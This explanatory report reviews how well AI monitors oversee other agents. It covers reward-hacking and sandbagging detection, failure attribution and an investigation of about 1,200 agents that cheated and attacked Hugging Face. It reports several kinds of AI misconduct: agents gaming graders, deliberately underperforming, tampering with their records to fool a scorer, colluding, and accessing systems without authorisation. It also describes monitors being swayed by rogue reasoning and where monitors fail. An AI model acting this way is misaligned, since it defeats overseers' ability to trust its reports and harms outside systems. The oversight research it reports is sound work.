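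Limits on tokens and turns may also make messages between agents harder to read. Anderson argues, without measuring the effect, that when developers train agents to work under an orchestrator within such limits, they reward brief communication, which may produce messages that outsiders can't follow. The nearest experimental evidence comes from single models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied models whose reasoning had become less informative, in some cases because of pressure to compress it. Messages between agents could become less informative in the same way, and requiring fixed formats and ordinary words would then sacrifice some of the efficiency that the training was meant to produce.

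The same researchers partly reversed the damage with further training that keeps the reasoning informative about the model's output. The training used no feedback from a monitor, so the models had no particular monitor to learn to fool. It also made monitors better at predicting the behaviour of models whose reasoning had not been degraded, as measured on three safety tests.

When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, a monitor may be able to examine its internal activity instead. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint included with a question, such as a leaked answer. Some of the models reasoned in text and others reasoned internally. The monitors' success depended more on the type of task and how much of the model's internal activity they could examine than on whether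 the model reasoned in text. A company that runs its agents on another company's models may not have access to that activity.

Companies could also choose agents that write out more of their reasoning. Инк notes that in OpenAI's earlier research, a fairly small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model also needed more computing power, so a company with thousands of agents would pay for the extra computing on every task.

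## How accurately do models judge the records of other agents?

A supervising model can have an agent's full record and still misjudge it. In tests on single records, the strongest models of 2026 caught nearly all cheating and about four in five cases of agents hiding their abilities, but they wrongly flagged one in twenty harmless records. That false alarm rate is a serious problem when misconduct is rare. Models do worse at finding the step that caused a group of agents to fail.

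### Testing monitors on labelled records

METR (2025) was already using AI monitors to check its evaluations of agents, but had no good way to tell how often the monitors were right. So it assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in cheating, or reward hacking, and in sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

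Contractors and METR staff read 2,690 of the records. They judged 1,014 harmless and found some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumed that the unread records were harmless, though it estimated that this was wrong for about 6% of them. It left the unread records out when it scored the monitors.

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", then having people check each case. It found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without getting caught. A second model then removed any mention of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. Both methods probably make the test easier than real monitoring, because the collection leaves out cheating that the searches missed, and METR says that its prompted examples are often obvious.

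METR's monitors read each record in pieces, with the first five messages repeated each time to show the task. They gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. A lower threshold for flagging catches more misconduct but raises more false alarms. METR set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5%, roughly what its staff could review during an evaluation. At that setting, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. GPT-5 did best overall.

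Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent, told to make a program run faster, instead changed the scoring software's clock so that it recorded only a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the record a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with timers. The monitors also rarely used the middle of the scale, which makes it hard to rank doubtful cases for human review.

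### A year later

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that the work always passed, and every model recognised this. The monitors still missed some less clear-cut cases.

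Two of the strongest models available, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson suspect a reworded request would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A company that switches its monitor to a newer model therefore needs to check that the model will label records, because if the software counts a refusal as "no flag", the record will look clean.

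Monitors got better at detecting reward hacking over the year, but hardly any better at detecting sandbagging. METR's results suggest this is because reward hacking usually shows in the code an agent writes, while an agent that fails on purpose may produce the same output as one that can't do the task. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, they caught about as much reward hacking as before but less sandbagging. METR thinks that finding real sandbagging may require comparing a model's performance across many tasks.

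The 80% figure may also be too optimistic for models that hide their ability well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the others.

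### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 records, of which 10 contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct with a 5% false alarm rate will flag 8 of the 10 bad records. It will also flag 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500. With about 508 flags in total, a reviewer has to read about 63 flagged records, on average, to find one real case.

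Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of the company's internal coding agents. At that pace, reviewing 508 flags would take about 17 weeks. For half the flags to be right, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08%, less than a sixtieth of the rate in these tests.

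A second check can shorten the list. If another monitor with the same error rates read only the 508 flagged records, it would flag about 6 of the 8 bad ones and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. A person would then have about 31 records to read, of which about one in five would be bad. But the two monitors together would miss nearly 4 of the original 10 bad records, compared with 2 for the first monitor alone. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they are similar models.

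The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common misconduct is. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. If 0.8% of records contained cheating, and a monitor flagged all of those and 5% of the rest, about 14% of its flags would be correct. If 4.1% contained cheating, about 46% would be. The same monitor could therefore seem much less reliable when it watches a more honest model.

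People can also use a monitor's scores to choose which records to read themselves, instead of treating the scores as final judgments. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditing agent working alone identified only one of three models that committed sabotage. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the records with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. For this purpose, the monitor only has to rank bad records near the top. It doesn't have to find them all when the auditor is judging a whole model, because a few bad records can be enough to make the model suspect.

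### Estimating how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate can be good even when many individual judgements are wrong, because the errors can be subtracted if their rates are known. Let d be the share of bad records that the monitor catches, f its false alarm rate, and F the share of all records that it flags. The share of records that are really bad, p, is then

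p = (F − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the monitor flags 875 of 10,000 records. If it catches 80% of bad records (d) and wrongly flags 5% of good ones (f), the share of records that are bad (p) is (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 5%. This gives an estimate of about 500 bad records, which accounts for the roughly 100 the monitor missed and the 475 good records it wrongly flagged.

The method is much less accurate when misconduct is rare. In the example with 10 bad records, chance alone would typically move the number of false alarms up or down by about 22, far more than the 8 correct flags. The estimate would be below zero in more than a third of such batches. Small errors in f also matter more. If the actual false alarm rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the company would estimate about 77 bad records when there were 10. With 500 bad records, the same error would raise the estimate only to about 563.

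A company can't assume that f stays the same, either. A new model behaves differently from the moment it goes live, while the monitor keeps judging it by rules written for the old one, according to Help Net Security's account of an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI. The company would have to measure the error rates again by having people read a random sample of the new model's records, both flagged and unflagged.

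Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore sound for common faults such as cutting corners on tests, where a company wants to know whether the rate is 5% or 10%. It is less useful for a rare attack, where one missed record may matter more than the average.

### Which agent caused the failure?

A supervisor of a group also has to work out which agent caused a failure, and at which step. This is called failure attribution. In 2025, several teams produced the first large tests of how well models do this.

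*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 failure modes. Six experts developed it by examining seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Some failures come from the system's design, such as when an agent disobeys the task specification or loses the conversation history. Others come from poor coordination, such as when an agent ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification. The rest are failures to check the result.

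The experts agreed with one another at 0.88, and an AI judge agreed with them at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models can therefore name the kind of failure nearly as consistently as people do, which made it practical to apply the list widely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later collection of 1,642 records that a model labelled.

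Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a test of whether models can identify the agent responsible for a group's failure. It contains 184 failures by 127 groups of agents trying to answer real-world questions, mostly by searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours deciding which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step.

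They looked for the "decisive error". A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. When a record contained several, the earliest counted as the cause. Even experts found this rule hard to apply. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and had to settle those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake it found, and repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for naming the step where the failure began, with 14.2%. Random guesses would have scored about 21% and 12%, so GPT-4o's best results were well above chance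 for the agent but only slightly above it for the step.

Accuracy also fell as the records got longer. On the longest ones, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step close to 0% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, did not consistently do better.

As with misconduct in single records, the judgements were more useful when combined across many cases. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures in one widely used system. Its developers could have learned which agent to improve without a reliable explanation of any one failure.

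*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the harder task of finding every error in a record, giving its location and saying what kind it was. The test has 148 records with 841 errors, from agents that searched the web or repaired software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the kind right for 18% of errors in the search tasks and 5% in the software tasks, an average of about 11%. Three of the eight models couldn't take in the longer software records.

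Simple errors, such as wrongly formatted output and ignored instructions, were the most common and made up 42% of the total. Models were worst at recognising the errors that a supervisor of a group most needs to find. Nearly all scored zero at spotting an agent that had lost track of earlier information or instructions, and most scored close to zero at spotting faults in how the work was divided and coordinated.

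### Better results in 2026

Part of the trouble in 2025 was that the Who&When records contain what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. If an agent uses a wrong date, the record may not show whether it misread a document or received the wrong date from another agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes it impossible to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. The paper's test, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full records, including each agent's instructions, the messages it received and its tool results.

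They also tried a method in which a model picks out suspect steps, then reruns the system from those points to test whether a change there would have altered the outcome. The table compares the best average results in percent. The two tests use different failures, so only the TraceElephant rows are directly comparable with each other.

| Test | What the judge has | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
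| Who&When (2025) | Agents' outputs | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Agents' outputs | 54 | 17 |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Full records | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Full records and reruns | 66.7 | 33.3 |

With outputs alone, the judges did about as well on the new failures as GPT-4o had done on the old ones. Full records raised accuracy in naming the step by more than three quarters, so a company can get better diagnoses from the same model by keeping fuller records. Rerunning the system added about three percentage points. The strongest judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025, and newer models may do better.

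Specialised models have improved the scores further. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a model built to analyse the sequence of steps in a record. On records from hand-built groups of agents, it identified the right step more than three times as often as a general language model reading step by step, though the general model's accuracy was low. *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest scores, with 81.6% accuracy in identifying the right agent and 63.9% in identifying the right step. Its method interprets each step using the steps around it and the general behaviour of the agent that took it. Its scores come from a different set of failures, so they can't be compared directly with scores on the older tests.

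Other methods get their evidence from experiments. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, which trains a fairly small model on records of failures with known causes. Researchers know the causes because they inserted the fault themselves or replayed the run with one action changed. Another method reruns a failed task many times and analyzes the results statistically. This can work for a web search, but a company can't repeat a task that has already sent payments to customers.

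### Why naming the step is harder than naming the agent

In nearly every test, models identify the agent at fault far more accurately than the step at fault. This is partly because there are more steps than agents to choose from, since a group of five agents may take a hundred steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the agent, if the same agent took both that step and the one at fault. If one agent takes half the steps, a judge will often blame it correctly by luck.

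Errors are also harder to locate when their effects appear much later. An orchestrator may divide a task wrongly at step 3, with no visible consequence until a search returns nothing at step 60. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the judges found the right step in 52% of cases when the error came in the last third of the record, 19% when it came in the middle third and 8% when it came in the first. The judges tended to catch errors that produced an immediate contradiction or a failed action. To trace an early error, a judge has to work out what the later agents would have done without it.

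People also find it harder to identify the step than the agent. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' experts scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be answers that another expert would have given.

The difference matters for repairs. If a supervisor identifies only the research agent as the cause of a failure, it can replace the agent or check all its work. If it also identifies step 12 as the source of the error, it can keep the first 11 steps and look for later work that relied on step 12. In a large project, the second repair may take much less work.

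### What these tests don't cover

Most attribution tests use small groups of agents. The hand-built system in Who&When has five agents, and its automatically generated groups took at most 10 steps. TRAIL's records are longer, some with several million tokens, but each covers one task. Who&When and TraceElephant assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. When hundreds of agents work at once, there may be no single sequence of steps to search. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a tool that reports on faults across several runs, but it assumes a moderate number of runs.

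The judges also know from the start that something went wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, defines attribution as beginning only after someone has judged the run a failure. In TraceElephant's main results, the judge also knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy on full records fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the step. A supervisor of a live group of agents usually has neither piece of information.

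Groups of agents can fail in further ways when their members keep information from one another, for instance because they work for different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several failures that have no counterpart in MAST. In one, agents never discover a capability they need. No single step in the record shows this failure, because the agents never ask for the capability.

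Attribution tests usually assign a failure to one culprit, which suits a typing mistake better than a harmful combination of choices. Suppose that in the payment example, one agent wrote the resending rule at step 10 and another wrote the numbering rule at step 40. Correcting either rule would have prevented the double charges. If both rules count as mistakes, the Who&When definition assigns the failure to step 10, the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Under their definition, the failure is assigned to step 40, because the second agent could still have chosen a safe way to number requests after step 10. The answer would change if another agent was responsible for testing the whole system and missed the fault. A supervisor that named only one of the two rule-writing agents would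 omit the other agent's contribution to the failure.

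## What happened when AI agents were used to investigate 1,200 others?

In August 2026, three researchers used AI agents to reconstruct what roughly 1,200 other agents had done together over one week. It is the fullest real test so far of whether models can understand a large group of agents. Unlike in the attribution tests, hundreds of agents had worked at once, and nobody knew the right answer in advance. The researchers produced a good account of the main events, but the investigating agents made errors that a careful person would probably have avoided, and the researchers discovered important parts of what happened only on the last day.

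### The incident

The 1,200 agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

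Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed between 7 and 13 July. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

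OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A working monitor could have raised the alarm earlier without understanding the group, because many records contained plain evidence of misconduct. Agents wrote excitedly about discovering the message board and acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The investigators had the harder job of explaining what the group was trying to do, how it was organised and why so many agents joined in.

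### Three people and 10,000 novels

Of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agents' records, including the visible reasoning, and a copy of the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, writes that the records contain as much text as roughly 10,000 typical novels. Reading one novel a day would take 27 years, and a context window of a million tokens would hold about seven novels.

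The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these agents managed nested trees of sub-agents, in which each agent could divide its job among others and combine their reports. OpenAI supplied the computing credit for free, and the work used about $400,000 of it, or about $300 per record. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. That was enough in principle to read every record once in well under an hour, so reading speed no longer limited the investigation.

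Much of the analysis consisted of "sweeps", each of which searched all the records for one kind of behaviour:

1. Sol went through every record, one context window at a time, looking for the behaviour. In one sweep, this was an agent helping others with no clear benefit to its own task.
2. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It also searched some of the records they came from, and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole record.
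4. The analysis agent wrote up how common the behaviour was and described the most notable cases.
5. The investigators read what they could of these documents and checked some of the evidence themselves.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of records. Together with other analyses, these produced well over a thousand pages, and reading and using the results became the bottleneck. Two of the sweeps looked for large joint projects and team structures, which a supervisor can't see in one agent's record. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of what those two sweeps produced.

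### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Omissions like this are hard to catch. If an agent makes a false claim about a record, someone can check that record, but a chart with missing data gives the reader no particular record to check.

Another agent compared two sets of records and reported several differences that did not exist. The investigators also asked an agent to search the records for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it did find some real conflicts between agents.

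The analysis agents had particular trouble with records that the agents under investigation had altered. Some of those agents had learned to make a record show a false result for a command, again to fool the scorer. A search for this tampering found 96 affected records, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases that the investigators knew of, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators think the tampering was often too complicated for Sol to follow, and expect the true share to be somewhat higher. All the tampering they found was small in scale and easy for a person to recognise.

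The investigators ran that sweep only after they came across tampering while following up on the results of an earlier sweep for deception, which had not picked it up. If tampering was as common in the roughly 285 records they had on the second visit, about 20 of those contained it. They may have missed it partly because one sweep on that visit asked about deceiving humans, and these agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer.

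Sloan argues in *Digital pantograph* that this is a general weakness of delegated reading, because a model that reads documents to answer questions returns only the answers, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The discovery of the tampering supports this argument, since it took people looking further into the results to realise there was something else to ask about.

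Even a simple percentage could depend on how Sol interpreted the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in altering their records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures may be correct answers to slightly different questions, but each on its own would give a reader a different idea of the group.

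The strangest error concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, giving it a dull, misleading description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never clearly said that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the attacking agent had approval from "the board". This was the message board, so the approval had come from the other agents in the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

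According to The Indian Express, Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" and said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The monitor that was lenient with Mythos 5 after reading its justifications had a similar fault. In an investigation, this fault could also affect which episodes the investigators saw, because the analysis agents selected them. Wijk and colleagues worry that the selection made the agents' motives look better than they were. They also worry about the opposite error, that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' work was. Reading more summaries by the same model would not remove either bias.

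### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators tried the obvious safeguard of having people check a sample of the claims against the original records, but neither the records nor the analysis made this easy. For example, the first message on the board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". This meant that the software threw away the output of the specified flaw, so the agent saw no way to complete its task and wanted suggestions. Other agents understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks, but a person had to read a lot of the surrounding record first.

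The agents had also developed their own vocabulary. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer by cheating, and a "ResetNexus" was something they hoped to use to restart their target programs. Wijk told The Indian Express that these terms often tripped up the AI analysis, and that by the end the investigators felt conversational in the agents' lingo. The investigators had to learn the terms before they could check whether the models had understood them.

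The analysis agents' reports were long, hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt, who did most of the work on the records, says the team tried to make the agents present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to check. The team checked the most important claims by hand as best it could, but had to trust the agents for much of the rest.

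Some of the checks also relied on agents. To estimate how much of the activity their 285 records covered, the investigators had an analysis agent take random messages from the board and search the records for the agent that wrote each one. It found the writers of three out of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later searched the same records more thoroughly and found six. The mistake did little harm, because both results showed that the records lacked most of the relevant activity. But if the investigators had used the first result as an exact figure, it would have been half what the more thorough search found.

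The investigators sometimes reported less detail when they could see that a result was weak. An analysis agent had drawn up 56 categories for the group's work, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned the messages to them. Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to alter records from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. They could not inspect how much context Terra had received for each message.

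### The story changed on the third visit

The investigators started with about 80 records, and OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, but they turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of that visit. By the end of the second visit, the investigators had sorted the messages into basic types and begun tracing some to their authors, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

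For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. An analysis agent again tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and probably the right agent for six more. Sol then picked out the most important messages that each agent had written or read, and explained them using the surrounding text. By matching the lists of written and read messages, the investigators could see which agents had acted on which messages.

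This revealed that one agent was coordinating others. The agent that started the board, PHASEONE10841, had handed its work to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent took a similar name and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was usually the coordinator's name.

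An agent that received its work third-hand might mention only the colleague that had asked it for help, so the investigators had to follow the chain of requests from record to record to see the coordinator's influence. Reading the records together showed something about a real group that reading them separately could easily have missed, but this worked only once the investigators had nearly all the records.

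They also came to see that the attack had grown out of the agents' much larger effort to fool the scorer. Media accounts had commonly described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, Forlini reports, but the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Locking the answers away more securely would therefore not have helped prevent the attack, though removing the impossible tasks might have.

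Greenblatt says that the investigators learned about the tampering, the coordinator and the broad structure of the group's projects only on the third visit, and in many cases reached a decent understanding only on its final day. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the analysis agents, because the data improved at the same time. A company with complete records of its own agents could start from a better position. Even the final dataset lacked a little under 10% of the activity on the board. The investigators never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also had no access to the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test what it would do in other circumstances.

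### Narrow questions and broad ones

Anthropic also had trouble choosing which records to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. AI agents helped to search about 141,000 records, and Anthropic announced three incidents. The search had missed a set of records in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission in August while collecting records for METR.

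Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That can't prove there were no others, but finding all the known cases again is a useful check. Models could work through much more material than the Hugging Face investigators had partly because the question was narrower. Anthropic wanted to know whether any record showed a particular kind of event, and a reviewer can usually answer that from one record.

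The Hugging Face investigation included tasks of this kind, and the analysis agents did well on some of them. The records did not include the time of each action. The analysis agents found points where an agent under investigation had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and wrote software to estimate the times in between. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and comparing them with the estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. One was about nine hours off. The tests over-represented parts of the records where known times were close together, so the investigators also had OpenAI supply the true times of 20 actions. For those that fell between known times, the estimates were within a few minutes.

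METR had noticed a similar pattern before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined what AI companies' internal agents could do. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or working out what an adversary was doing. METR had also found in earlier work that agents often showed poor judgement in analyses like this one.

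An investigator can easily check time estimates by hiding a known time and comparing the estimate with it, but there is no known answer to check against when the question is what 1,200 agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. An analyst also has to judge how far to believe the agents' own explanations, which is a form of modelling an adversary. The most interesting questions about the group therefore required the kinds of work that METR had already found agents to be weak at.

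### Would people have done better?

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports, with a better sense of what was uncertain. Better instructions to the agents helped somewhat. But the investigators are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

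The investigators are also clear that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI. Fifty people reading a novel's worth of text a day would have needed 200 days to get through the records. They would then have had to summarise their findings for one another, and would have lost details just as agents do. Nobody gave the same records to people and to models, so the comparison rests on the investigators' judgement. They are in a good position to judge, though, because they saw both the errors and the evidence that the agents had overlooked.

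The analysis produced some useful findings, although Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI came up short in this real-world test. Greenblatt says the team mapped the overall story and got a pretty good picture of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, such as whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted. Findings about common behaviour seem fairly solid. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some time joined the attack, for example, and a few misread records would hardly change that. The investigators are much less sure about rare behaviour. In their sweeps, they found only weak examples of agents trying to hide from people, but they say they can't rule out stronger ones, especially if there were only a few.

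How much they could learn also depended on OpenAI. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small and arguably less important part of what happened, but the company called the collaboration an important precedent.

### Is the task getting harder?

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it depended heavily on AI output of doubtful quality. He stresses that the incident was not easy to understand, even though the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying. He also claims that the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to help.

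One investigation can't establish a trend, and AI help has improved for some tasks. Monitors that check single records now catch more reward hacking than they did a year earlier, but hardly more sandbagging. No comparable measurements exist for groups of agents this large. Greenblatt's claim is best read as the judgement of someone who has tried to do the work. He supports it with four conditions that made this case easier than future ones may be.

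The agents reasoned and communicated in natural language. Their messages were cryptic, but people could learn to read them, and the agents often stated plainly in their reasoning what they were trying to do. The investigators depended on this throughout. If agents did most of their reasoning internally, as newer models increasingly can, investigators with complete records might know what 1,200 agents did but have to guess why.

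The incident was also small compared with what Greenblatt expects, such as misconduct by teams of agents that run entire companies. The investigators spent $400,000 investigating about a week of activity, most of it related to a single test. In a company run by agents, the misconduct would be mixed with far more ordinary work, and investigators would first have to separate the two.

The agents were also not generally much more capable than people, though they may have been better at a few narrow things. Once the investigators had the context, they could follow most of the agents' plans and see the mistakes in them, such as the agents' false belief about the scorer. Investigators who could not understand a group's plans would have to rely on an analysis agent's account of them, even with unlimited time to check it.

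Finally, the investigators had no strong reason to think that their analysis agents would sabotage the work, but they had some grounds for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and it was also running about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Those agents had knowingly taken part in unwanted activity. Wijk and colleagues add that reading the records might have made cooperation with other agents more salient to the model. They did not notice Sol lying about its findings, but they are not confident that they would have.

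## Can a supervisor be trusted when it is the same kind of model as the agents?

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, and it was also the model behind some of the agents it was reading about. A supervisor this similar to the agents may share their blind spots and miss their mistakes. It may favour their work because that work resembles its own. It may also see a fault and deliberately protect the agent responsible. Any of these could lead it to report no problems, so researchers need a different test for each.

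| Danger | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared blind spots** | Give the supervisor and the agents the same questions, with known answers | They get the same questions wrong more often than chance would produce |
| **Favouritism** | Have several models judge the same work | A model scores work from similar models higher than other judges do, at equal quality |
| **Deliberate protection** | Keep the record the same and change what a bad verdict leads to | The verdict changes, or the supervisor's reasoning admits a fault that its verdict denies |

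A test for favouritism between similar models can easily pick up shared blind spots. A judge that accepts a similar model's wrong answer may be making the same mistake rather than favouring that model.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful records. If their errors are independent, both miss the same record in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same records, the pair still misses 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

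0.01 + 0.09r

where r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). At r = 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this overlap. Simply counting how often two models agree won't do, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. The measure counts only agreement beyond that:

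κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, κ (kappa) is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two monitors with the same miss rate, κ on the harmful records equals r in the formula above.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure for multiple-choice questions and named the new version CAPA. CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as complete opposites.

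They then compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. The result may not carry over to judging agents' records, because the tests used multiple-choice questions and the models date from early 2025 or before. If it does, a company that picks the strongest available supervisor for its strongest agents will tend to pick one that overlooks the same things the agents do.

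Copies of the same model can behave even more alike. In one experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission" for their first story. Another group could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

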